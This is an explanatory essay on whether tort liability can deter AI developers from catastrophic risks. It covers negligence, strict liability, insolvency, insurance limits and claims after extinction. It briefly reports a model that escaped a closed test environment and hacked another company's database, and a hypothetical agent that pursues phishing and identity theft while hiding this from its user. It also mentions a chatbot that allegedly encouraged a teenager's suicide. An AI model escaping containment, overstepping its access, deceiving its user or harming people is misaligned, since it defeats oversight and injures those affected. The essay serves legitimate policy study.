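# Liability for AI catastrophes that leave no one able to sue

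## How the threat of a lawsuit is meant to prevent harm

Tort law lets people who have been harmed sue whoever caused the harm and collect money. It covers car crashes, botched operations, trespass and faulty goods, and in the last few years American courts have begun to hear tort claims against companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Some legal scholars want to rely on tort law much more. They argue that making developers pay for the harm their systems do gives them a financial reason to make those systems safe, without requiring an official to work out in advance how. But an AI catastrophe could cost more than the responsible company owns, put the courts out of action, or kill everyone who might have sued, and then nobody could collect.

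### Torts, claimants and damages

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. The person who sues is the claimant (in the United States, the plaintiff), and the party sued is the defendant. They need not have dealt with each other before, so a pedestrian can sue a driver who hits her even though they have no contract. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, AI developers likewise owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not those people are customers.

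With AI it is less obvious whom to sue. One company may train a large general-purpose model, a second may adapt it to a task, and a third may sell the result. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants tort law to be the main tool for governing AI risk, said in a podcast interview (AXRP episode 28, *Suing Labs for AI Risk*) that the claimant could potentially sue all three. In most American states she can collect the whole award from any one of the liable companies, which must then recover the others' shares from them. In the remaining states each company pays only for its own share of the fault. Under either rule she never gets more than the full award.

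A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which are money to make up for the harm she suffered. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of someone who carelessly causes $3,000 of property damage and may have to pay the owner that amount. Compensatory damages also cover pain and suffering, though these are much harder to value in money. In exceptional cases, a court adds punitive damages to punish or deter. Weil wants to use punitive damages in a new way.

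Damages compensate people who are injured. They also deter harm, because people who expect to pay for it have a reason to avoid it. A government fund that paid every victim of an AI accident would provide compensation without deterrence, because it would not change the developers' incentives.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

To establish negligence, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and thereby caused an injury the law recognises. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and was not too remote a consequence of it. A typical case is a driver who kills someone while looking at a phone.

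One AI example is the suit against OpenAI over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him. The complaint alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps. The dispute is over whether OpenAI took enough care, because negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

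How much care is reasonable? A common answer is an inequality that carries the name of the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution it skipped, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If a $1,000 repair would have removed a 1% chance of a $500,000 injury, skipping it is negligent, because the repair costs less than the $5,000 of expected harm. *Unsettled Law* (2024) applies the formula to AI and runs into trouble over the precautions: for a system with so many possible uses, it is unclear which measures count as reasonable.

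Under strict liability, the defendant pays for harm it caused, whether or not it was careful. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that create large risks even when the people doing them take precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples. He wants courts to apply the same rule to creating powerful AI systems that nobody understands.

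Courts may well decline to impose strict liability on AI developers. Ramakrishnan points out that they have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. The Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, also excludes any activity in common usage, and releasing models that can, say, design new pathogens starts to look common once many companies do it. Neither obstacle would prevent a legislature from making such capabilities subject to strict liability.

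Product liability makes the commercial seller of a defective product pay for injuries the defect causes, without proof that the seller was careless. It grew partly out of sympathy for claimants who could not see how products were made. In a 1944 California case about a Coca-Cola bottle that burst in a waitress's hand, one judge remarked that an injured person can hardly know the manufacturing process as the manufacturer does. Liability is still strict for a flaw in a single item, like that bottle, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that it has moved back towards negligence for faulty designs and missing warnings, because the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate.

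A companion chatbot that urges a child to hurt himself would probably fall under design defects, if a chatbot is a product. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Product liability also requires that someone sold or distributed the product, and some of the more alarming AI accidents may involve no sale. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into another company's database. Ramakrishnan cites this as a sign of what models can do before any customer uses them.

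### Why carelessness is hard to prove

To win a negligence case, a claimant normally has to name something the defendant should have done. Weil (2024) writes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, which makes such a step hard to name. A developer can follow every established practice and still release something dangerous.

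In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent chooses phishing and identity theft as the easiest way to do this, and it hides what it has done, so a careful user would notice nothing. The victims must prove that the developer left out a specific precaution that would have prevented this, and there may not be one. They could argue that the developer should not have released the agent at all, but Weil doubts courts would consider that argument. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have been enough.

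Ramakrishnan thinks this misstates the law. Courts sometimes find that an activity was too dangerous to carry on at all. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and he expects that a jury would punish one that tried. He would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's clear malfunction alone, to spare claimants the cost of gathering evidence.

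Ramakrishnan's argument seems stronger for egregious behaviour by a chatbot. Weil's worry is more persuasive where the danger was a small chance of something terrible. In the drug case, the court could ask what the maker knew or should have known about the drug's harms. With a frontier AI system, a jury would have to find the risk unreasonably large even though experts disagree about its size, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

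Many tort scholars have concluded that the opacity of AI makes fault too hard to prove and that strict liability should therefore replace fault-based liability. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that they have left out the price of insurance. Under strict liability, the developer's insurer would cover many injuries that health insurance already covers, and the public would pay for the duplication through higher prices. If the gain in safety is smaller than that extra cost, the people the rule is supposed to protect end up worse off. This objection is serious for everyday injuries but weaker for a catastrophe that would exhaust every policy involved.

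### From paying for harm to preventing it

The economic case for liability starts from the idea of an externality, which is a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it and that its price leaves out. Users hurt by a product can put pressure on the company by complaining or switching to a competitor, but strangers hurt by it have no such leverage.

Suppose a developer is about to release a system with a 2% chance of an accident that costs outsiders $1 billion. The expected harm is 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million. If nobody can sue, none of this appears in the developer's accounts, and money spent on protecting outsiders is money lost. Now let the victims sue and collect in full, whether or not the developer was careful. It faces an expected bill of $20 million, which it can reduce by buying safety measures. With three measures on offer, at invented prices, the sums look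 like this:

| Measures taken | Spending on safety | Chance of accident | Expected damages | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $20 million | $20 million |
| First | $2 million | 1% | $10 million | $12 million |
| First and second | $6 million | 0.5% | $5 million | $11 million |
| All three | $12 million | 0.1% | $1 million | $13 million |

The developer takes the first two measures and stops, because the third would cost another $6 million and save only $4 million in expected damages. Stopping there also minimizes the total cost to the developer and outsiders combined. This is what economists mean when they say that liability makes a company take precautions up to the point where the marginal cost equals the marginal benefit. Liability does this without a regulator having to know what the measures are.

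A perfectly informed court applying negligence would require the same two measures, since they are the ones that pass Hand's test. But a developer that took them would owe nothing for the 0.5% chance that remains, which affects its decision to release the system. Suppose the release would earn $9 million before safety spending and damages. Under negligence, the developer spends $6 million on safety, keeps $3 million and goes ahead. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $5 million in damages, so it would lose $2 million on average and waits.

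Waiting is right if the $9 million is all the good the system does. Ramakrishnan objects that it often won't be, because general-purpose technologies bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer. If the example included $5 million of such benefits, the release would be worth $14 million against costs of $11 million, but strict liability would still block it. Weil would subsidise the useful work directly. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help with finer decisions, because a developer that pays for every misuse of a piece of code will still train its model to refuse requests for it, however many honest people make them.

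Both men assume that the threat of a lawsuit affects the developer's behavior before any accident. In theory, developers are deterred because they expect to pay, so liability can work even if juries make a good deal of error. Weil argued in the AXRP interview that awards may be very noisy as long as they roughly track the risk and are not systematically too high or too low. But liability does not deter a developer that knows it will never have to pay.

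### Four catastrophes

For a lawsuit to follow a disaster there must be someone to bring it, a court to hear it and enough money to meet the award. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they weigh up safety rules. (Tort awards tend to run lower, partly because they leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it.) Using the regulators' figure:

| Catastrophe | Harm at $10 million a life | Claimant? | Court? | Enough money? |
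|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths | $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes, with insurance |
| 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Collapse of the legal system | No fixed figure | Yes, the survivors | No | Doubtful |
| Extinction (8 billion deaths) | $80 quadrillion | No | No | No |

When 100 people die, the liability system can work roughly as the theory says. Relatives can sue, the courts are open, and insurance can cover the damages. Weil believes liability policies max out at around $10 billion, which would cover 1,000 deaths at $10 million each.

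If an AI catastrophe killed a million people, there would still be plenty of people left to sue and, we assume, working courts. But the damages would be a thousand times the largest insurance policy. Weil's original paper assumed a far higher limit on what is insurable, $1 trillion, but even that would leave nine-tenths of the damages unpaid. The company would go bankrupt, and any further deaths would not increase what it pays.

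A disaster that wrecked power, communications and government might cause the legal system to collapse, whether it killed fewer than a million people or many more. Survivors would have strong claims but no court to hear them. The company might still have assets on paper, but nobody could order it to pay or enforce the order.

Extinction would also leave no one alive to sue. The figure of $80 quadrillion, several hundred times the world's annual economic output, counts only people now alive, not later generations. The developer's staff have some reason for caution because they would die too. As Weil says, though, the prospect of their own deaths gives them less reason for caution than bearing the full loss of eight billion lives and all future civilisation would, and the law adds no further reason.

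Weil uses the term practically non-compensable harm for harm for which nobody could collect an award. It comes in three kinds: extinction, harm so disruptive that the legal system stops functioning, and harm that leaves people and courts in place but is too large for any company or insurer to pay. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such scenarios. Whether he is right depends on how likely they are, but even a low probability can be enough. In an interview, he imagined a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. At $10 million a life, the first risk comes to $1 billion of expected harm, the same as an accident certain to kill 100 people, and the second comes to $80 billion.

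## Harms too large for the company to pay

Someone is judgment-proof if their assets and insurance are too small to pay what a court would award. For example, an uninsured driver who owns $30,000 would lose the same $30,000 whether a court ordered him to pay $100,000 or $1 million for an accident, so harm beyond $30,000 gives him no reason to drive more carefully.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how a company's inability to pay for all the harm it might cause affects safety. One of his examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident there could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the utility may build the plant anyway, only because it cannot lose more than its $100 million.

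### Shavell's model

Let x be the cost of the care a company takes and p(x) the probability of an accident. The probability falls as x rises, though each further dollar of care reduces it by less than the one before. If an accident does harm h, the total cost to society is

x + p(x)h

and the best level of care is the one that makes this sum as small as possible. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it does will choose that level.

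Now suppose the company's assets, y, are smaller than h. Under strict liability it can lose only y in an accident, so it minimises

x + p(x)y

instead. Since y is smaller than h, each reduction in risk is worth less to the company than to society, and it stops buying care too soon. (The formula assumes a company that cares only about its average outcome. Shavell also covers those that dislike risk.)

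Suppose an AI developer faces a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster and can halve that chance for $200 million. The precaution reduces the expected harm to society by $500 million (0.5% of $100 billion), so the developer should buy it. But if the developer has only $20 billion to lose, the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $100 million (0.5% of $20 billion), so it won't spend the $200 million.

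Suppose a second $200 million would halve the risk again. Society would want this too, since it saves another $250 million, but not a third round, which would save only $125 million. What the company does depends on how much it has to lose:

| Company's stake | Expected cost with no precaution | With one | With two | Company buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | $300 million | $450 million | None |
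| $50 billion | $500 million | $450 million | $525 million | One |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $700 million | $650 million | Two |

The first precaution becomes worth its cost to the company when it has $40 billion at stake, and the second when it has $80 billion at stake. This illustrates Shavell's general result that a company takes no care below some level of assets, and that above that level its care rises with its assets.

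The same problem affects the decision to release the system. With $20 billion at stake and no precautions, the developer expects to pay $200 million in damages. If the release earns $300 million, the developer's expected gain is $100 million. Outsiders bear an expected $1 billion of harm and recover an expected $200 million in damages.

Insolvency is less of a problem under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a court would count both precautions as reasonable care. A company that spends $400 million on them then owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so it will buy both once the expected cost of carelessness exceeds $400 million. That happens at a stake of $40 billion, half the stake needed under strict liability. Shavell explains that reasonable care removes liability under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability.

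This counts somewhat against Weil's preference for strict liability. But negligence helps only where a court can identify the precautions a developer should have taken, which is hard with frontier AI. A developer with $20 billion would skip both precautions under either rule. Negligence also does not correct the decision to release the system.

A company with $20 billion in assets and a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in harm would pay a fair premium of $1 billion for full insurance, but $800 million of that would cover losses it would never have borne. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral company in this position buys no cover, and that a risk-averse one also buys none if its assets are low enough. This is the main economic argument for making insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005) returns to this remedy in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

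### Spending money that the victims would get anyway

Shavell treated care as effort with a money equivalent, which keeps the calculations simple. When a company spends actual money on safety, however, that money is no longer there for victims to collect. If a disaster then bankrupts the company, the spending has cost it nothing, because it would have lost the money anyway. So the prospect of bankruptcy works like a subsidy for safety spending. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that a potentially bankrupt company may therefore take too much care as well as too little.

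With this effect included, the company minimises x + p(x)(y − x). The developer that buys the $200 million precaution has $19.8 billion left to lose, and a 0.5% chance of losing it adds $99 million in expected cost. Its total expected cost is $299 million, compared with $300 million under the simpler formula. Doing nothing still has an expected cost of $200 million. The subsidy therefore reduces the precaution's $100 million disadvantage by only $1 million.

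In general, the subsidy on each dollar spent on care equals the chance of going bankrupt, so for a rare disaster it is tiny. Under the formula, a company takes too much care only if its remaining assets exceed (1 − p)h, where p is the chance of disaster and h is the harm. For a company with $20 billion left and a potential harm of $100 billion, p would have to be above 80%. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, likewise concludes that Beard's effect would not offset the judgment-proof problem for catastrophic risks.

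Liability also gives a company no financial reason to make a disaster smaller but no less likely if the remaining harm would still bankrupt it. A company with $20 billion would go bankrupt whether the harm was $100 billion or $50 billion, so a shutdown system that halved the damage would save it nothing, however cheap the system was.

### Evidence from hazardous industries

If the model is right, companies should try to keep dangerous work away from their assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs of this in industries where workers' exposure to a hazard can cause disease many years later. The damages in such cases are large, and the delay gives a company time to arrange its affairs to avoid paying them. One way is to leave the hazardous task to a small, separate firm with few assets.

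One study used regressions to examine the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, a period that includes the liability rule changes of the early 1970s. It linked those changes to substantial shifts in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and suggested that companies were shedding dangerous work on a significant scale. The evidence is indirect because it consists of counts of new firms, without data on why people founded them. Higher liability can also draw in new firms through ordinary competition, whether or not those firms could pay their debts.

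*Accidents Waiting to Happen* finds more mixed results by comparing toxic releases across American states that introduced strict liability for polluters at different times. After allowing for the possibility that pollution itself influenced which states adopted the rule, it finds that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe. Small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

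The best evidence comes from oil and gas wells in Texas. In 2001 the state passed a law requiring every producer to hold a bond, in effect private insurance for environmental damage the producer could not afford to pay for. Insurers priced the bonds based on each firm's finances and safety record. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used this change to study how firms had behaved while bankruptcy protected them.

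Each producer had to comply with the rule when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had already assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when to comply. This let Boomhower compare bonded and unbonded firms in the same month.

According to Boomhower's online appendix, about 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate was about 7% in both years. The smallest four-fifths of firms also cut their output by about 5% as they became bonded, with no comparable drop around renewals in other years.

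Environmental damage fell too:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Wells abandoned unplugged by departing firms, per lease | From about 0.08 to 0.025 |
| Total wells abandoned in this way each month | From about 16 to 3 |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | Down 22–24% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active drilling rig | Down about 69% |

Some of this could have happened without the bond. Boomhower checked the other rules Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. He also compared Texas with Louisiana, which lowered the estimated fall in blowouts to 51%. That figure is less certain than the others because blowouts are rare and he could not reliably match them to individual firms. He could match violations, which fell among small drillers but not large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).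 Part of the improvement came from the worst small firms leaving, and most of their production went to larger companies with better records.

Despite the bond, Texas had more than 12,000 wells with unknown or insolvent owners by April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026). A campaigner quoted there blames the sale of ageing wells to ever smaller companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find the same pattern across the United States. Low-earning wells are especially likely to change hands, often passing to firms with less revenue. After the transfer, they produce about as much as similar wells, but the new owners are less likely to plug them.

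This evidence supports Shavell's basic claim that companies take more risk when bankruptcy limits what they can lose, but it is a poor guide to how strongly an AI developer would respond. Four-fifths of the Texas producers took in less than about $1.05 million a year. Their insurers could also look up how many accidents each producer had had, while nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes.

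### How much a frontier developer could pay

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, estimates that the most insurance anyone can buy commercially is about $20 billion. The largest policies he found, for airlines and nuclear operators, were in the low billions of dollars, but some companies hold several. His estimate is twice Weil's figure but still small compared with most of the harms in question.

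Developers do not have that much insurance now. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harms, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit how much the insurer pays for any single error. A developer whose model helped shut down a power grid might have no cover for the damage.

So could these companies pay $20 billion themselves? Trout went through the main ones using figures from around mid-2025:

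| Company | Finances at the time | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Net assets in the hundreds of billions each | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion; lost about $5 billion in 2024 | Unclear |
| xAI | Valued at $80 billion; backed by Elon Musk | More likely than the other start-ups |
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion | Perhaps, by raising more money |
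| Mistral, Cohere | Annualised revenue of about $30 million and $100 million | Probably not |

Whether a company could pay an award can change quickly, because valuations do. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.75 trillion, which is nearly thirty times Trout's figure and closer to the stock market values he gives for the four large companies, in the low trillions. Selling new shares worth 2% of the company's value would raise $35 billion, more than enough to pay a $20 billion award.

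Trout concluded, to his surprise, that insolvency is not the main problem with developers' incentives. He had previously argued that it was. His intuition is that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He thinks the race for market share matters more, since a start-up that falls behind may go out of business before it has an accident.

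He is probably right about awards of $20 billion. But he chose that sum because insurers could cover it, and the worst AI catastrophes would cost far more. At the $10 million a life that American regulators use, the relevant amounts compare like this:

| Sum | Deaths it would pay for | Share of the damages for 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of commercial insurance: $20 billion | 2,000 | 0.2% |
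| A large company with net assets of, say, $300 billion | 30,000 | 3% |
| Surplus of all US property and casualty insurers: $1.1 trillion | 110,000 | 11% |
| Anthropic's supposed market value: $1.75 trillion | 175,000 | 17.5% |

Any of the larger developers could pay for 100 deaths, but none could pay for a million. Mistral might be unable to pay for a few hundred, while Alphabet could probably pay for tens of thousands. The last row is the most misleading, because nobody could collect $1.75 trillion from Anthropic after a disaster.

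### Market value is not money for victims

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and it mostly reflects profits that investors expect but the company has not yet earned. If Anthropic's model had just killed 100,000 people, customers might leave and governments might forbid the company to run its models. Investors would then expect far less profit, and the share price would collapse before any court had awarded damages.

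The shares also belong to the shareholders. Under limited liability, they can lose what they invested but ordinarily owe nothing towards the company's debts. Courts sometimes make an exception and hold a parent company or other shareholder liable, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The company could try to sell new shares to pay the victims, but it would have to sell them at the price after the disaster, to investors who knew their money would go towards compensation.

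A court could collect only the company's property, and much of an AI start-up's property is hard to sell. Trout notes that most of it consists of algorithms, brands and know-how, which tend to lose much of their value when a firm fails. The staff can leave for a competitor, because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. Computer chips are easier to sell, but they would cover little of the damage from a catastrophe. Trout valued the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus supercomputer at about $4 billion, and he was not sure that xAI owned them.

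Victims would not be first in line even for this. As *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* explains, people with tort claims are unsecured creditors, who rank behind lenders with a claim on particular property. If a developer had borrowed against its data centers, the lenders would take those first. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, went bankrupt facing potential tort claims of at least $40 trillion. Under a plan that a bankruptcy court approved, some people who had become addicted stood to receive as little as $3,500. (The Supreme Court later rejected the plan, because it went beyond what bankruptcy courts have power to do.)

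Market value still matters for deterrence, because shareholders who would lose $1.75 trillion in a disaster have a strong reason to want safety, even if the victims would never receive most of that money. Trout's criticism that the standard model leaves out future profits is fair here. If y includes everything the owners stand to lose, a company worth that much would buy both precautions against the $100 billion disaster.

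But the owners would suffer much of that loss even if nobody could sue, because the share price would collapse anyway. Liability adds only the threat of losing whatever value would survive the disaster. The loss also stops growing once the company is worthless, so the owners would lose no more from a million deaths than from the smallest accident that would wipe out the company's value. And the same $1.75 trillion gives them a reason to hurry, if they think that value depends on staying ahead of their competitors.

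Making developers able to pay more may not make them more careful. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, doubts that raising the limit on liability far above $200 billion would have that effect, and expects developers to scale back their activity instead. In Shavell's model, a company with more to lose keeps buying precautions as long as they are worth their price, so the effect of a higher limit depends on whether any worthwhile precautions are left to buy. Scaling back may be the right response if a system is too dangerous to release and nobody knows how to make it safer.

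Even $1.75 trillion is small compared with the largest harms. The system Weil imagined has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, which comes to $1 billion of expected harm. Owners who would lose $1.75 trillion in that event have an expected loss of $175 million, so they would turn down a $300 million precaution that removed the risk entirely. The same system has a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction, for which the expected harm is $80 billion and the owners' expected financial loss is $1.75 million, leaving aside their own deaths.

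## Harms that leave no claimant and no court

A company that could pay any award still pays nothing if nobody can sue it. English common law once had this gap for ordinary deaths, because a personal claim ended when the person who held it died. If a man broke his leg through someone else's carelessness and then died, his heirs could not take over his claim.

At common law, the relatives of a person who was killed had no claim of their own for the death. In *Baker v Bolton* (1808), a husband and wife were riding on top of a stagecoach when it overturned. He was bruised, and she died about a month later. The husband, whose wife had helped him run his public house, sued the coach's owners. The judge, Lord Ellenborough, told the jury that a civil court could not count the death of a human being as an injury. The husband could recover for his bruises, and for his distress and the loss of his wife's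 company up to the moment she died, but for nothing after that. The jury awarded him £100.

A coach passenger who lost a leg could once claim years of lost earnings from the coach's owners, but one who died at the scene left no claim. It was therefore cheaper for the owners to kill a passenger than to maim him. An AI developer whose system might cause extinction is in much the same position, because extinction would leave no one to sue.

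### How the law gave the claim to survivors

After the railways had made fatal accidents common, Parliament passed the Fatal Accidents Act of 1846, which let close relatives claim for what a death cost them. New York passed a similar law the next year, and the other American states followed. Lawyers call these wrongful-death statutes. Survival statutes instead pass the dead person's own claim to the estate.

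Suppose a careless driver hits a woman, who dies after a month in hospital, leaving a husband and two children. Her estate can claim the hospital bills, the month's lost wages and, in many states, her pain during that month. Her family can claim the income she would have brought home and, in many states, the loss of her company.

Neither claim includes what her life was worth to her. A few states, including Connecticut and New Mexico, allow damages for that, but most do not. In Filan's AXRP interview, Weil called the omission a weird quirk of tort law that should be removed for other reasons, and said it matters more where the risk is catastrophic.

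Damages leave out the most when someone young and single dies instantly, because there are no hospital bills or period of pain to compensate, and perhaps nobody depended on the victim's income. If the average award for a death were $2 million, a developer would refuse to spend $3 million on a precaution that would save one life on average. An American regulator, who would value that life at $10 million, would consider the precaution well worth the money. So courts can give a company too little reason to take care even when it has plenty of money and the victims have relatives.

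Both kinds of statute also require survivors. When someone dies without heirs, the estate ordinarily goes to the state, but after human extinction there would be no state to receive it.

### When the relatives die too

How bad would a disaster have to be before claimants ran short? Suppose that everyone has four relatives who could sue over their death, and that a disaster kills people at random. If it kills a share *q* of the population, the chance that all four relatives of a given victim also die is *q*⁴. For a world of 8 billion people:

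| Share of people killed | Deaths | Chance that all four relatives die | Deaths with no relative left to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 0.01% | 80,000 |
| 50% | 4 billion | 6.25% | 250 million |
| 90% | 7.2 billion | 66% | 4.7 billion |
| 100% | 8 billion | 100% | 8 billion |

The first rows are too low because real disasters don't kill at random, and families who live together often die together. Even so, most victims would leave someone behind until the disaster had killed most of humanity, so a shortage of claimants matters mainly close to extinction. The money would run out earlier, well before a million deaths.

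Courts could fail well before a catastrophe left no claimants. If they closed only temporarily, the claims might survive. During the American Civil War, Northern creditors could not sue in Southern courts, and in *Hanger v. Abbott* (1867) the Supreme Court held that the time limit for suing was paused while the war kept them out. But the prospect of such claims would deter a developer only to the extent that it expected courts to reopen, somebody to still be able to prove what happened, and the company to still have assets. If it put the chance of all this at 10%, a possible loss of $20 billion would affect its decision as much as a certain loss of $2 billion.

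### People who will never be born

Extinction would also prevent the existence of everyone who would have lived later. If those people could be claimants, they would vastly outnumber the living, and a guardian might sue for them now. The argument would go like this:

1. Extinction would deprive future people of lives worth living.
2. To deprive people of lives worth living is to harm them.
3. A guardian can sue to protect people who cannot act for themselves.

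Children already sue through guardians, and some courts have gone further. In *Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital* (1977), the Supreme Court of Illinois let a girl sue over a mistake the hospital made before she was conceived. The hospital had given her mother, then 13, blood of the wrong type. The daughter was born more than eight years later with injuries she attributed to the transfusion. In *Minors Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of their own generation and generations not yet born.

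The weak premise is that extinction would deprive future people of anything. The daughter in *Renslow* was born and had injuries to show the court, and the Philippine court could assume that later generations would exist and need forests. But if humanity dies out, the future people the guardian sued for never exist, so nobody has missed out on a life. If humanity survives, they are born and have lost nothing.

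Many philosophers think extinction would be terrible partly because of the lives it would prevent. They say that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. That may be a good reason to prevent extinction, but tort law compensates particular people for what has happened to them. In *The Value of Existence* (2015), Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz argue that existing can be better for a person than never existing, but they deny that never existing would have been worse for that person, because there would have been no such person.

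Courts already avoid comparing existence with nonexistence where they can. In "wrongful life" cases, a child with a serious disability sues a doctor whose mistake kept the parents from learning of the condition in time to avoid the birth. Most American courts that have considered such claims have rejected them, often because they see no way to compare living with a disability to never being born. They are unlikely to attempt the comparison for billions of unidentified people.

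A legislature could avoid the difficulty by letting an official sue on behalf of future generations without having to prove that anyone in particular had been harmed. But this would be public enforcement, much closer to regulation than to tort.

### Suing over the risk itself

Living people are exposed to the risk now, while they and the courts still exist. Could they sue before anything happens?

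Anyone who sued would first need standing, the right to bring a particular dispute before a court. In American federal courts, a claimant must show an injury that is concrete, affects her personally, and has happened or is about to happen. She must also show that the defendant caused it and that the court could do something about it.

The Supreme Court applied this strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and only those people could claim damages for the false label. The others had only faced a risk that the agency would send out theirs. The Court added that someone who faces a serious and imminent risk may be able to ask for an order preventing the harm, even if she cannot get damages for the risk.

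A small risk is sometimes enough to sue over if enough people face it. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The rule gave each person a lifetime risk of skin cancer of about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so the court could infer that two to four of them would get cancer because of the rule.

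This reasoning does not apply to extinction. The members' cancer risks were largely independent, so with half a million members and a risk of 1 in 200,000 each, the chance that at least one would fall ill was about 92%. If the risk were instead a 1 in 200,000 chance of extinction, the expected number of deaths among the members would also be 2.5. But because either all of them would die or none would, the chance of even one death would remain 1 in 200,000. Adding members increases the expected harm but not the chance that anyone is injured.

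Sharing the risk with everyone else is less of an obstacle to suing. The Supreme Court has said that a concrete injury still counts when many people suffer it, because otherwise nobody could challenge the most widespread harms.

Tort law separately requires actual injury, whichever court hears the case. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), a railway pipefitter had spent about an hour a day for three years working in asbestos dust. He had no disease, but he feared cancer, and his own experts estimated his added risk of dying at between 1% and 5%. The Supreme Court refused him damages for the fear because he had no symptoms. Some state courts make companies pay for medical checks after such exposure, but those awards don't compensate people for the added risk.

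### Is a risk already a harm?

Claire Finkelstein, a law professor and philosopher, argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposing people to a risk damages their welfare even if the injury never happens. In her view, people have an interest in being free of unwanted risk, separate from their interest in avoiding the injury itself. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger seems to have done something to him, even if the gun doesn't fire and he never finds out.

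John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky take the opposite side in *Unrealized Torts* (2002). They see a tort as a wrong that one person does to another by injuring her. In their view, careless conduct that has injured nobody may be blameworthy but is not yet a tort, and a higher risk of later injury is not a present injury.

The law is mostly consistent with Goldberg and Zipursky's view, and for everyday risks there are good reasons for this. Every motorist puts thousands of strangers at slight risk, and letting them all sue would create vast numbers of claims for fractions of a cent. A company that has paid everyone in advance for the risk of injury also should not have to pay full damages to those who are injured, because it would be paying twice. But if the advance payment replaces those damages, the few who are injured get almost nothing.

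The problem of charging twice disappears with extinction, because no later claim could be paid. Weil imagines a system with a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone. At $10 million a life, the risk to each person is worth $10. If all 8 billion people could collect that amount, the developer would owe $80 billion, which is exactly the expected harm that ordinary damages leave out. So if courts treated the risk as a harm, they could in principle restore the full incentive while everyone was still alive.

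They would still have to estimate the risk. If the true chance were 1 in 100 million, each person would be owed ten cents. Nobody would sue alone for such a small amount, so the claims would need a class action, in which one case covers everybody. The result would closely resemble a charge on risky development, which a government could impose without a lawsuit.

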